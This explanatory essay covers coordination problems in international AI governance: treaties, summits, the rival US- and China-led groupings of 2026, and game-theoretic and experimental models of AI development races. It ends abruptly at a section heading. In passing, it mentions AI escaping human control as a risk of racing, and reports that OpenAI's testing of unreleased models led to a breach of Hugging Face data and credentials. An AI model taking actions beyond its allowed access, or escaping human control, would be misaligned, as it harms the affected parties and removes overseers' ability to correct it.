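# Coordination problems in international AI governance: agreement, expertise and sustained attention

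## Who would have to agree, and what has been agreed so far

International AI governance is the effort by states, companies and international bodies to manage artificial intelligence across borders, through treaties, declarations, shared standards and common institutions. Much of it concerns frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. A handful of companies build these models, nearly all of them in the United States and China. Governments and companies say they want to avoid disasters from frontier models, but by December 2026 they had agreed on very little that binds the companies that build them. One group of explanations for this involves coordination problems, in which each party would do its part if it expected the others to do theirs.

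### The parties and what they want

The United States is home to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and its government opposes international rules in principle. Michael Kratsios, the White House's head of science and technology policy, told delegates at the summit in New Delhi, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). He argued that governance should be local, with rules for particular uses and sectors so that businesses know what to expect. President Trump also argues that stronger regulation could let China overtake American companies. But the United States endorsed the summit's closing declaration, which Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) interprets as a hint that it may accept cooperation as long as it stays voluntary.

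China's government wants the United Nations at the centre of AI governance and presents AI as a public good that richer countries should share. Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026), the closing text of a conference China hosted in Shanghai, is the fullest recent version of this position. Most of its fifteen points concern development, including open-source software, data, training, trade rules and help for poorer countries. But it also asks leading AI companies to pursue research "with prudence" and calls for AI to always remain under human control. Another point asks for stable supply chains and fair competition for companies from all countries, which seems to refer to the American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China.

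The European Union has few developers near the frontier, but it has a lot of law, including the AI Act, which sets rules according to risk for anyone who sells or uses AI in its single market. In *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), a speech published by the EU's diplomatic service, Roberto Viola of the European Commission asked for an independent scientific baseline for governments' decisions. He also described an "AI-first approach" and new public computing centres, so the EU wants to catch up as well as regulate.

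Middle powers are states with diplomatic or economic weight but no leading AI developer of their own. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes them as dependent on technology they neither develop nor fully control, and as having to choose between closed American systems and Chinese open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. Some hope to pool computing power or to write common standards that others will adopt. They also worry about being cut off. Members of the G7, the group of seven large advanced economies, discussed "trusted partner" access to American models at their June 2026 meeting, according to *China pitches free AI for the developing world* (Stan, 2026).

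Poorer states mostly ask for capacity, meaning the staff, knowledge, money, equipment and legal power to use AI and to govern it. In consultations for the UN's 2026 meeting on AI, governments ranked capacity-building first, while nearly every other group that took part ranked safety first, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), a briefing for a meeting of officials and experts that July, with a summary of what they said there.

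Any agreement would also have to change how AI companies behave. Anthropic and OpenAI both restrict access to their models in China and describe the American lead as a matter of national security, yet both have called for cooperation with China on safety. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), an Associated Press story, provides the clearest example. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown in AI development. He wanted the United States to hold back China's progress, partly by keeping the chip restrictions, but also wrote that controlling the pace of AI development globally would require China's cooperation. China's foreign ministry responded by complaining of "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition".

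### Why governments seek agreement at all

A national regulator has power over the companies and machines on its own territory, but harm from AI can start elsewhere. A criminal group in one country can use a model built in a second to attack a hospital in a third, where the regulator has no power over the developer. Europe and China both recognise this problem. Viola warned in Geneva that people can use AI as a weapon to probe power grids, and the Jiemian text lists finance, electricity, telecommunications and transport as systems that frontier models could endanger.

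Models can also spread across borders, because a trained model is a file of numbers, called weights. Once a developer publishes the file, anyone with suitable hardware can run it, and no authority can recall it. Keeping the weights secret helps only partly, because a rival can question a closed model many times and train its own model on the answers. Safeguards that one country requires of its own developers do not carry over to copies made elsewhere. American officials have accused China of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from American systems; Beijing replies that Washington wants a monopoly.

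The remaining reason is that if one country makes its companies test for longer or release less, work and customers may move to a country that does not. Viola spoke of a "race to the bottom" in which countries pursue technical advances regardless of the consequences. Trump and the EU both start from much the same premise, that the less regulated competitor gains. Trump concludes that the United States should regulate less, while the EU sees this as a reason for countries to agree on rules together.

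The United Nations (2026) wrote of AI's opportunities and risks that "no country can address either alone". The journalist Maria Ressa made the same point to UN News (2026), then asked whether the member states would act. Kratsios's view that governance must be local directly contradicts them both, and he speaks for the government with the most frontier developers under its jurisdiction.

### Binding and non-binding instruments

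Here, "instrument" means any agreed text that sets out what states or companies should do, from a treaty to a summit declaration. A binding instrument creates a legal duty, while a non-binding one creates only a political or moral expectation. A government that ignores a non-binding instrument may damage its reputation but breaks no law.

Treaties become binding in stages. A government first signs, which signals support and an intention to ratify. It then accepts the treaty's duties by ratifying it, usually after a vote in its parliament. The treaty enters into force when enough parties have ratified it, and until then even those parties have few obligations to each other. News reports often cover only the signing, which makes AI treaties look further along than they are.

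A legally binding treaty may provide for no inspections, while a voluntary arrangement may give government testers hands-on access to a model before its release. The table therefore shows separately whether each agreement is binding and whether it provides for any checks. It covers the main international instruments and two newer groupings, one led by the United States and one by China.

| Instrument | Who takes part | What it asks | Does anyone check? | Force and status |
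|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI summit declarations (Bletchley Park 2023, Seoul 2024, Paris 2025, New Delhi 2026) | Governments that choose to endorse each text | Shared aims and voluntary cooperation | No | Non-binding; latest in February 2026 |
| Council of Europe convention on AI | 21 signatories, among them the US, UK, EU, Japan and Canada; not China | Protection of human rights, democracy and the rule of law where AI is used | A conference of the parties, once in force | Binding in form; one ratification; not in force |
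| UN scientific panel | 40 experts serving in a personal capacity | Nothing of states or companies; it assesses evidence | Not applicable | First report July 2026; three-year remit |
| UN Global Dialogue | Open to all UN members; 163 countries sent delegations in 2026 | Attendance and exchange of views | No | Non-binding; next session May 2027 |
| G7 Hiroshima process | G7 governments, and companies that volunteer | A code of conduct and public reports on how companies follow it | The OECD collects reports but does not audit them | Non-binding; reporting framework updated in 2026 |
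| Network of AI safety and security institutes | Government testing bodies; ten founding members, including the US, UK, EU and Japan; not China | Shared test methods and joint exercises | No check on members; institutes test models when developers agree | Non-binding; founded November 2024 |
| Company commitments | Developers that sign | Published safety frameworks; early access for government testers | Partly, through that testing | Voluntary |
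| Pax Silica | 24 signatories, led by the US | Cooperation on supply chains for chips, AI and minerals | No | Non-binding declaration of December 2025 |
| World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) | 37 members, led by China | Cooperation and capacity-building | No check on developers | Founding treaty signed July 2026; leadership then still unsettled |

The summits are the best-known of these efforts but have produced the least substantive agreements. The fourth was held in New Delhi (Nolan, 2026, *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*), and the summits' focus has shifted over time from safety toward adoption and development. The United States and China both endorsed the Bletchley declaration, but the United States declined to sign in Paris, then rejoined the signatories in New Delhi.

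The convention is the only item in the table that would put binding human-rights duties on states' use of AI. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened it for signature in September 2024, and the Council of Europe (2026) counted 21 signatories after Albania signed in June. In late October 2026, however, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed only one ratification, by the EU on 15 May. The treaty takes effect more than three months after five parties have ratified it, at least three of them Council of Europe member states. It therefore could not have been in force in December 2026, even if four more parties had ratified it the day after that count.

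Entry into force would also change less for frontier developers than one might expect of a treaty. The convention excludes national security. It applies in full to public authorities and companies acting for them, but lets each party decide how to deal with the rest of the private sector. Norway and the EU have declared that they will apply its principles to private companies, the EU through its existing AI Act. Ukraine chose to take "other appropriate measures" instead. The United States signed in 2024, under the previous administration, but has not ratified.

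Of the two UN bodies, the panel handles evidence and the Dialogue handles politics. According to Chatham House, the panel's first report counted more than 40 types of AI governance instrument worldwide and found governance largely voluntary and concentrated at the level of companies. The General Assembly created the Dialogue as a yearly meeting for governments and other stakeholders. It cannot bind the United States or China, and its output in 2026 was a summary by its two co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* (2026) lists capacity, infrastructure, human rights and the protection of children as the themes on which views converged. The next session, in New York, is the last the Assembly has authorised so far.

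The G7 began the Hiroshima process in 2023 under Japan's presidency. Companies answer a common questionnaire about how they manage risk, and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, publishes the answers. The 2026 update added sources of data. Readers can compare companies' answers, but they still rely on what each company chooses to report.

The broadest company promises date from the 2024 Seoul summit, where sixteen developers, including one from China, promised to publish the level of risk at which they would hold back a model. Testing agreements with governments give outsiders closer access to the models themselves. The American institute in the network, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, made such agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024 and with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. On 2 June, Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to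 give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before its release. The order rules out any mandatory licence but leaves open what officials should do with the access and whether the Center's testers will take part.

Even so, experts at the Brookings meeting complained that they could see little of how the companies manage risk internally, beyond what the companies publish. One expert thought this more alarming after OpenAI's testing of unreleased models led to a breach of internal data and credentials at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

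### The summer of 2026

In June and July 2026, governments met about AI in Évian, Washington, Geneva and Shanghai. The meetings allowed a direct comparison of the American and Chinese programmes.

The United States acted first with its own project, Pax Silica. The State Department held the project's second summit on 25 and 26 June. Ten partners joined, including the EU, Germany and the Netherlands, and the United States and 34 other nations signed a statement supporting a pro-growth approach to AI. It was less clear what members receive in return. Several Brookings experts saw no public plan behind the initiative and reported that many signatories wanted reassurance about future access to American models. The US government had just delayed the release of Fable 5, a new Anthropic model, which showed that access could stop.

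At the UN Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, American delegates said that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs, while the Chinese side offered its cheap, open models as a way to narrow inequality between countries, according to the Reuters account in The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The two governments had disagreed over the venue before the meeting. The United States spoke against the project in the Security Council the day before the UN launched it in September 2025, as CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* notes. China supports both the Dialogue and the panel. Its officials also promoted open models to lower-income countries at a neighbouring UN event the week of the Dialogue, according to Semafor's *China pitches the world on open-source AI* (2026).

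Ten days later, on 16 July, twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement of China's own organisation, WAICO, in Shanghai. President Xi called it "an important milestone in the history of AI development", in the words of Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), a Chinese state news report. Speakers at Brookings saw an exercise in optics without clear commitments, and remarked that no Western and few African countries had joined. They were right about the West, but the annex to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) names ten African states among the founders and three more among the eight countries that joined soon after. Countries can also belong to both camps, as Kazakhstan has since it joined Pax Silica in June and WAICO in July.

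The United States and China agreed most closely on what the dangers are. Participants at the Brookings meeting thought that accounts of AI risk were converging across forums, and noted that Chinese law already uses the categories of misuse, malfunction and systemic risk found in the international scientific reports. The two governments disagreed about how to respond. China wants global institutions centred on the UN and wide distribution of open models, while the United States wants national rules and partnerships through which its allies buy American chips and software.

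The United States and China did keep a direct channel. Trump and Xi had agreed in May to start government talks on AI, the first under this administration, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) advised limiting those talks to an exchange of technical practice on cyberattacks, weapons-related misuse and unreliable systems. It recommended leaving out export controls, open-source policy and access to American models, which made up most of what the two sides had disputed over the summer. A week before Xi's planned visit to Washington in September, Samm Sacks, a China scholar at Johns Hopkins University, told the Associated Press that a formal agreement "may be near impossible", and that it would be enough for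 the two presidents to acknowledge that AI endangers both countries.

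## Coordination problems and conflicts of interest

By the end of the summer of 2026, the United States and China described the dangers of AI in similar terms but still disagreed about how to respond. Each might hold back if it could count on the other to do the same, or at least one might press on even if the other held back, because being the only country to do so is worth too much. These explanations call for different kinds of agreement, and game theory, the mathematical study of decisions that depend on what others decide, can distinguish them precisely.

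The parties to a coordination problem want the same outcome but fail to reach it because they doubt each other. In a conflict of interest, a party gains by breaking a deal even when it expects the others to keep it, so reassurance alone doesn't help.

### A two-state example

Suppose two states must each decide whether to restrain their AI developers or let them race. Both states face the same payoffs:

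| | The other state restrains | The other state races |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrain** | 4 | 0 |
| **Race** | 3 | 2 |

Each state does best by making the same choice it expects the other to make. If the other restrains, a state gets 4 from restraining and 3 from racing, and if the other races, it gets 2 from racing and 0 from restraining. The game therefore has two Nash equilibria, outcomes in which neither state can gain by changing only its own choice. Both states restrain in one and race in the other, and both prefer the one in which they restrain. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, an assurance game or a trust dilemma.

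If *p* is the probability that the other state restrains, restraint is worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Restraint is at least as good as racing when 4*p* is at least 2 + *p*, so *p* must be at least 2/3. A state that thinks its rival is 60% likely to hold back will therefore race, even though both states prefer mutual restraint.

If the lone racer's payoff rises from 3 to 5, racing is worth 2 + 3*p*, which is more than the 4*p* from restraint at any probability. Both states race and get 2 each, although both would prefer the 4 they would get from mutual restraint. This is the prisoner's dilemma, the standard example of a conflict of interest. If the lone racer gets *T*, restraint pays only when *p* is at least 2/(6 − *T*). The required confidence is 80% when *T* is 3.5 and 100% when *T* is 4, and no level of confidence is enough when *T* is above 4.

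A bargaining problem looks like a coordination problem from outside. Both states prefer any agreement to none, but they disagree about which one to have, for example whether it should lift the American chip restrictions or leave them in place. The textbook example is "Bach or Stravinsky", in which two friends want to go to a concert together but like different composers. Torges, in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, points out that such agreements enforce themselves once the parties reach them, because a party that leaves hurts itself. But parties who expect to meet again may turn down an acceptable deal now in the hope of a better one later.

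States may also have no common interest. A state that is confident of winning might value a race at 5 and mutual restraint at 4. It would then refuse even a perfectly enforced agreement unless the other side offered it something else.

AI governance could involve several of these games at once. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of scenarios for testing language models, matches capability races to the prisoner's dilemma, adopting safe practices to the stag hunt, and standard-setting to games like Bach or Stravinsky. An argument about one area may not apply to the others.

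### The payoff that people disagree about

Much of the dispute over AI races concerns what a state gains by racing while the other holds back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reconstruct the view of those who want their country to race. On this view, the first state to control artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as the best humans at every mental task, would gain a "decisive strategic advantage", enough power to dominate everyone else. Racing alone would then be much better for a state than mutual restraint. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that it would not be, because a race to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, is too dangerous. It describes the race as a trust dilemma, in which both states would prefer mutual restraint and each would race only if the other did.

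Whether a state faces a prisoner's dilemma or a coordination problem can depend on how bad it thinks a catastrophe would be. Suppose victory would be worth 5 to a lone racer, but racing carries a 15% chance of catastrophe. If the state values catastrophe at 0, racing alone is worth 4.25 on average, and the state faces a prisoner's dilemma. If it values catastrophe at −5, racing alone is worth 3.5, and with the rest of the table unchanged it faces a coordination problem. Governments also disagree about the probability of catastrophe, which widens the gap between their assessments.

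Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, build a two-state model around this trade-off. They use surveys of AI researchers to justify a 15% risk of catastrophe from racing, and treat a pause as completely safe. Each state's best choice then depends on how bad it would be to lose control of the AI, how much the winner gains over the loser, how far apart the two states are, and how uncertain they are that anyone can build superintelligence. Four outcomes are possible:

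- In "safe harmony", catastrophe looks so costly that both states pause without needing reassurance.
- In "trust", each state pauses if it expects the other to pause.
- In "subversion", the leader pauses out of caution, and the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake.
- In "preemption", both states race. This includes the prisoner's dilemma and is most likely when the two are nearly level.

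States are more inclined to pause when losing control would do more harm or when the winner would gain less. Roussel and colleagues think the scope for a pause is limited now but growing as concern rises. Their subversion case is a warning against treating the problem as symmetrical, since a leader and a laggard can face the same danger and still play different games. Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, reports a similar split in a 2025 model by Abraham and colleagues, where the race is a prisoner's dilemma for some parameter values and a coordination game for others.

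### The Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gave an early answer to the question of how much safety racers give up without an agreement, and later work still builds on it.

In their model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds. Here *e* stands for enmity. At 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

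In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it has added *ε* to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = *µ*/(*en*). Teams therefore take fewer precautions when they have more rivals, when they dislike those rivals more, and when skill matters less relative to risk-taking (a low *µ*). If *µ* is at least *en*, they take every precaution.

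Armstrong and colleagues then let teams learn their own capability, and finally everyone's. Setting *µ* to 2 in their formulas gives the following risks of disaster:

| What each team knows | 2 teams, enmity 1 | 5 teams, enmity 1 | 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 5 teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

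More rivals and more knowledge each make the race more dangerous in every row. A team that knows it is weak cuts precautions to compensate, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind cuts them to stay ahead. But if skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, extra teams can reduce the risk, because the winner is then more likely to be a strong team that had no need to cut precautions. Full public knowledge can also be safer than private knowledge when both *µ* and enmity are low.

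The result about knowledge poses a problem for international agreements, which usually depend on openness. A state that opens its laboratories to reassure a rival may also reveal how small its lead is. But the teams in this model can't make agreements, so the model is weak evidence on whether openness helps to keep one. Armstrong and colleagues themselves note that secrecy can make trust harder to build.

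### Later race models

In the 2013 model, each team chooses its safety level once. *To regulate or not* (2019) spreads the race over many rounds, so players can respond to what their rivals did in the previous round. Safe development costs more and takes longer, but players who skip precautions bear the risk themselves. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) uses a similar race in which outsiders may also discover that a team has cut corners, after which it earns nothing.

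Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, gives illustrative estimates of how a common rule would affect a race between three AI companies. The model covers the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human experts in every field. When the companies race, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a common rule set the share of computing power that each company could spend on making models more capable, the period would last 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 4.1%.

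Companies in this model race both because each wants the commercial prize for arriving first and because each counts only its own share of the danger it creates for all of them. Gan finds that removing the prize first would close more than 90% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. That figure is partly due to the order of removal, and averaging over both orders attributes 65% of the gap to the prize. If the race carried a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, the average would be 44%. The prize matters a lot in all these cases, which fits the importance of the lone racer's payoff in the two-state example.

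These figures describe a scenario and don't estimate the real risk. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, then adjusted the pull of the prize until companies chose to spend half their computing power on research. This method therefore attributes to the prize any speed that the other motives can't explain. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, no value for that pull reproduces the assumed race.

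Gan's results on partial measures may be more useful. When one company slows down alone, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the industry gets only part of the benefit. If every company devoted a quarter of its computing power to safety without slowing down, the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75% to 53.6%. But if all of them immediately published every research finding, they would slow to the coordinated pace without a rule, because none could get ahead. In practice, companies publish late, keep some work private and worry about foreign rivals.

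Gan also summarises a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh, in which two firms find it harder to keep to a slower pace when they can hide their capabilities. This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that ignorance was safest. The results probably differ because Fudenberg and Koh's firms are trying to maintain mutual restraint, so each needs to see whether the other is still holding back, while Armstrong's teams have no such arrangement.

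### An experiment on racing

Models show what perfectly calculating players would do, while *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave. The study recruited 471 participants online, of whom 340 finished. Each participant played a company racing against one other company.

In each round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points immediately, 2.4 against a Safe rival and 2 against an Unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for Safe. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points but could then lose everything. The risk rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe,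 up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

Fernández Domingos and Han predicted before collecting data that people would play more safely with a maximum risk of 90% than with 60%, but participants did not. Their general appetite for risk did not predict their choices either. The 10% group behaved differently from the other two, but the paper is inconsistent about the direction. Its statistics indicate more Unsafe play in that group, while according to a figure caption there was less.

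The clearest pattern, from a later exploratory analysis, was that a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were roughly twice as high after a rival had done so. In the type of regression that the researchers had registered in advance, this estimate was smaller and just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The evidence for the claim in the title is weaker still. Players who were behind took more risks in some versions of the analysis, but the effect depended on what they had done in the previous round and on which variables the researchers included.

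The experiment also differs from the AI problem in that two Unsafe players earned more per round than two Safe ones, and the risk fell only on the person who took it. It therefore provides some evidence that people copy a rival's risk-taking, but not about whether a danger shared by everyone would make them hold back. The researchers' calculations for four simple strategies suggest that a high enough risk might favor restraint. At a maximum risk of 90%, the only equilibrium was to start Safe and then copy the rival, whereas at the lower levels it was better to start Unsafe.

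### Whether the leading powers want an agreement

In *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, Leicht rejects the idea that AI governance is a coordination problem. Leicht mainly disputes the payoff of 4 in the two-state example, arguing that the powers that matter don't value a shared agreement more than what they already have.

Leicht starts with the United States, which builds most frontier models and controls much of the supply of chips. It could change how companies develop AI mostly through its own laws, so it needs little from other countries. It also has no domestic standard that it wants to export. Leicht accepts that many of the largest harms can start beyond the reach of American law, but doubts that this gives the US government enough reason to make concessions.

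The argument about China is that no agreement it leads can succeed without American support, because other countries fear losing access to American chips and models. Events in 2026 partly support this. No Western country joined WAICO, but Kazakhstan belongs to both WAICO and Pax Silica, which shows that joining a Chinese initiative doesn't automatically put a country outside the American camp. Leicht adds that both powers would find inspections risky, since inspectors might need access to models that each side guards as strategic assets.

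Leicht argues that middle powers can't fill the gap because they have little leverage and know less about AI than the governments they would like to constrain. Their proposals can also look like attempts to catch up. Even a deal that suited everyone today might not last through the negotiations. The EU's AI Act began as technical consumer legislation and almost failed once AI became politically important, because ministers and heads of government reopened compromises that their officials had made.

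This explains well why broad treaties have failed so far, but it is weaker as a claim about what kind of problem AI is, because interests change. In Leicht's own example, the naval arms race after the First World War ended with a treaty in 1922, once Britain could no longer afford it and the United States had little need for more ships. Leicht expects that an AI race could also become costly enough for its leaders to want a way out, and calls that future situation a coordination problem.

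Chesterman's *The Tragedy of AI Governance*, published by Just Security, gives three causes of failure, which lie partly within states. The first is that power has moved from governments to companies. By 2022, industry produced all but three of the dozens of significant machine-learning models that Stanford's AI Index tracked, and Google was spending as much on its DeepMind laboratory as the US government gave to all non-defence academic AI research. The second is that states fear driving innovation elsewhere if they regulate too firmly. The third is that global institutions handle shared problems badly, as climate change shows, and give companies little room to participate directly. As a result, those with the most power to regulate AI have the least interest in doing so, and vice versa.

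Only the fear of losing innovation is structured like a race between states, and even that could be either a coordination problem or a prisoner's dilemma. The claim about corporate power also needs qualifying, because governments can control AI companies when they decide the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. Chesterman notes that China broke up some of its own technology companies between 2020 and 2023, and in 2026 the US government delayed the release of an Anthropic model.

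### How many people would have to agree

In *An easy coordination problem?*, Grace (2026) asks why a pause should be so hard to arrange. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have all said that AI poses a huge risk. They are rich, capable and able to talk to one another. Grace thinks that if they decided together to stop, they would probably win over the other people they needed and work out the details of verification. China's leader would also have to agree, but Grace sees no reason to assume that he couldn't be persuaded.

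One objection is that many more people could undermine the agreement. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that counted 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, and warns that the least cautious developer may determine the outcome for everyone. Dasdan likewise counts companies, universities, states and open-source communities among the players. But very few of these have the chips and staff to work at the frontier, so Grace's point is stronger for an agreement to slow the most advanced models than for one that tries to control every later copy.

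A more serious difficulty is that Grace assumes the leaders want to stop. Talking works well for coordination problems but poorly for prisoner's dilemmas. If a handful of people could settle the matter by phone and haven't, they may not be trying very hard, as Grace suspects, or each may prefer to race, given their beliefs about their rivals and their own chances.

### Whether racing always pays

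Dasdan gives the most formal version of the pessimistic case, with five conditions for what he calls a structural tragedy:

1. Several independent actors make their own decisions.
2. Each chooses between restraint and pressing ahead, and pressing ahead harms the others.
3. Pressing ahead pays more whatever the others do.
4. Everyone would be better off if all showed restraint.
5. Serious obstacles stand in the way of enforcement.

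Dasdan proves that the third and fourth conditions together make universal racing the only equilibrium of a single round, even though everyone would prefer universal restraint.

To support the third condition, Dasdan argues that a developer whose rivals hold back can capture the market, and that one whose rivals press ahead must also press ahead or become obsolete. The second claim also holds in a coordination problem, so only the first distinguishes the two games, and it depends on whether capturing the market outweighs the added danger. Dasdan calls the condition plausible but doesn't claim to have established it for AI, and accepts that AI may turn out to be an assurance problem.

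The fourth condition fails if one actor expects to win and prefers the race. Dasdan replies that an AI disaster would also hit the winner, that nobody knows in advance who will win, and that rivals can copy or steal a lead. These are good reasons for a government to doubt its chances, but they don't help if it is overconfident.

Dasdan argues that enforcement is difficult because there is no world authority and software is hard to monitor. But repeated dealings can sustain cooperation even in a prisoner's dilemma. In the two-state example with the lone racer's payoff at 5, a state that breaks the agreement gains 1 now but loses 2 in every later round if the other side responds by racing for good. Dasdan's formula then implies that restraint can last if each state sees violations at once and values the next round at least a third as much as the present one. Slower or less reliable detection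 makes this harder. The threat of retaliation also depends on there being a next round, so it won't deter a state that expects a single violation to bring permanent dominance.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing to build AGI is a mistake even for a selfish state. They identify four premises behind the case for racing: AGI is feasible soon, it would give its owner a decisive advantage, a country's security depends on who gets that advantage, and other countries are racing or soon will be. They begin with a prisoner's dilemma in which a state gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if neither state races, 2 if both race and 0 if only the other races.

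The first step is to lower the value of mutual racing from 2 to 1. AI could escape human control, but people could also misuse it, states could start wars to prevent a rival from getting it, and societies could break down under rapid change. Making AI follow its developers' intentions would fully address only the first of these dangers. Safety research also needs time, and a warning that a system is dangerous is of little use if competition keeps the developer from stopping.

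They then lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, because a decisive advantage may be harder to achieve than its advocates think. It might require a very large lead, which rivals could erase by stealing the model or sabotaging the data centre. Racing alone is now worth no more than mutual restraint, so they conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

This is true only in a narrow sense. With their revised numbers, racing is as good as restraint if the rival holds back, and better if the rival races. A state with any doubt that its rival would hold back would therefore still race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn readers not to rely on the exact figures, but the tie concerns how the outcomes rank as well as their values. Their case therefore also depends on their arguments that a state which holds back makes its rival less likely to race, and that agreements backed by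 verification and sanctions could make racing alone less attractive. They also discuss threats to sabotage a rival's AI projects, which they think might slow a race temporarily but could lead to military escalation.

### What leaders say and do

A government racing to develop AI might want mutual restraint but distrust its rival, or it might want to win whatever the rival does. Its behaviour looks the same in both cases. Calls for others to slow down are weak evidence that a government wants mutual restraint, since anyone in a prisoner's dilemma would like the other side to restrain itself. What leaders say they would gain from being first and what they would give up for a deal are more informative.

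American statements suggest that Washington places a high value on winning. In 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build AGI first. The government's 2025 AI Action Plan called it "imperative that the United States and its allies win this race". Together with Kratsios's rejection of global governance, these statements suggest that many officials see either a prisoner's dilemma or no common interest. But Trump agreed to talks with China in May 2026, which would make little sense if Washington thought it had nothing to gain from cooperation.

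The evidence on whether China is racing to AGI is mixed. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a 2025 study by Ó hÉigeartaigh, which found that neither public rhetoric nor known investment supported the view that it was. They warn that Americans who assume it is could start the race they fear. On the other side, Roussel and colleagues report that the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, pointed to the head of Alibaba, who had announced a plan for superintelligence and more than $53 billion of investment. Neither one company's ambition nor Beijing's call for human control of AI settles what the Chinese state wants. China has also tied its proposals to open supply chains, while Amodei wants both Chinese cooperation and continued chip restrictions. Even if both sides prefer some agreement to none, they would still have to bargain over its terms.

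Company leaders can act together when the terms suit them. On 29 September 2026, five AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) and the chip maker Nvidia joined Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It commits the companies to internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*), although Open Magazine reported that the White House was considering giving it legal force (*Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, 2026).

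The accord supports part of Grace's argument, since most of the necessary American companies signed it. But Gan points out that it contains no penalties and no limit on speed. In Gan's model, the accord's audits could make development somewhat safer, but each company would still gain as much from getting ahead. The signatories agreed on precautions they could all adopt while continuing to compete, and left out a limit on speed, which would have tested whether they wanted the race to slow.

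## Disagreement about how great the danger is

Two governments that want the same outcome can still fail to agree because they expect different things from AI. Whether a state would rather race or hold back depends partly on how much harm it expects, how soon, and from which systems. A government that expects a catastrophe within two years will accept sacrifices that seem absurd to one that expects AI to improve office software.

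### What governments can be unsure about

A government may not know how bad the harm would be. For example, an AI-assisted cyberattack might close one hospital for a week or cut off a country's electricity for a month. The government may also not know the threshold of capability beyond which serious harm becomes likely or hard to reverse, or whether other governments see the danger as it does.

Two governments that privately agree about the danger can still end up racing if each doubts that the other agrees. In the two-state example, a state that would get 3.5 from racing alone holds back only if it is at least 80% sure that its rival will too. Suppose that a state with no fear of catastrophe always races. A frightened state that thinks there is a 25% chance that its rival is unafraid can be at most 75% sure that the rival will hold back, so it races. If the rival reasons the same way, both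 race, although each would have held back if it had known what the other believed.

### Experiments on averting a shared loss

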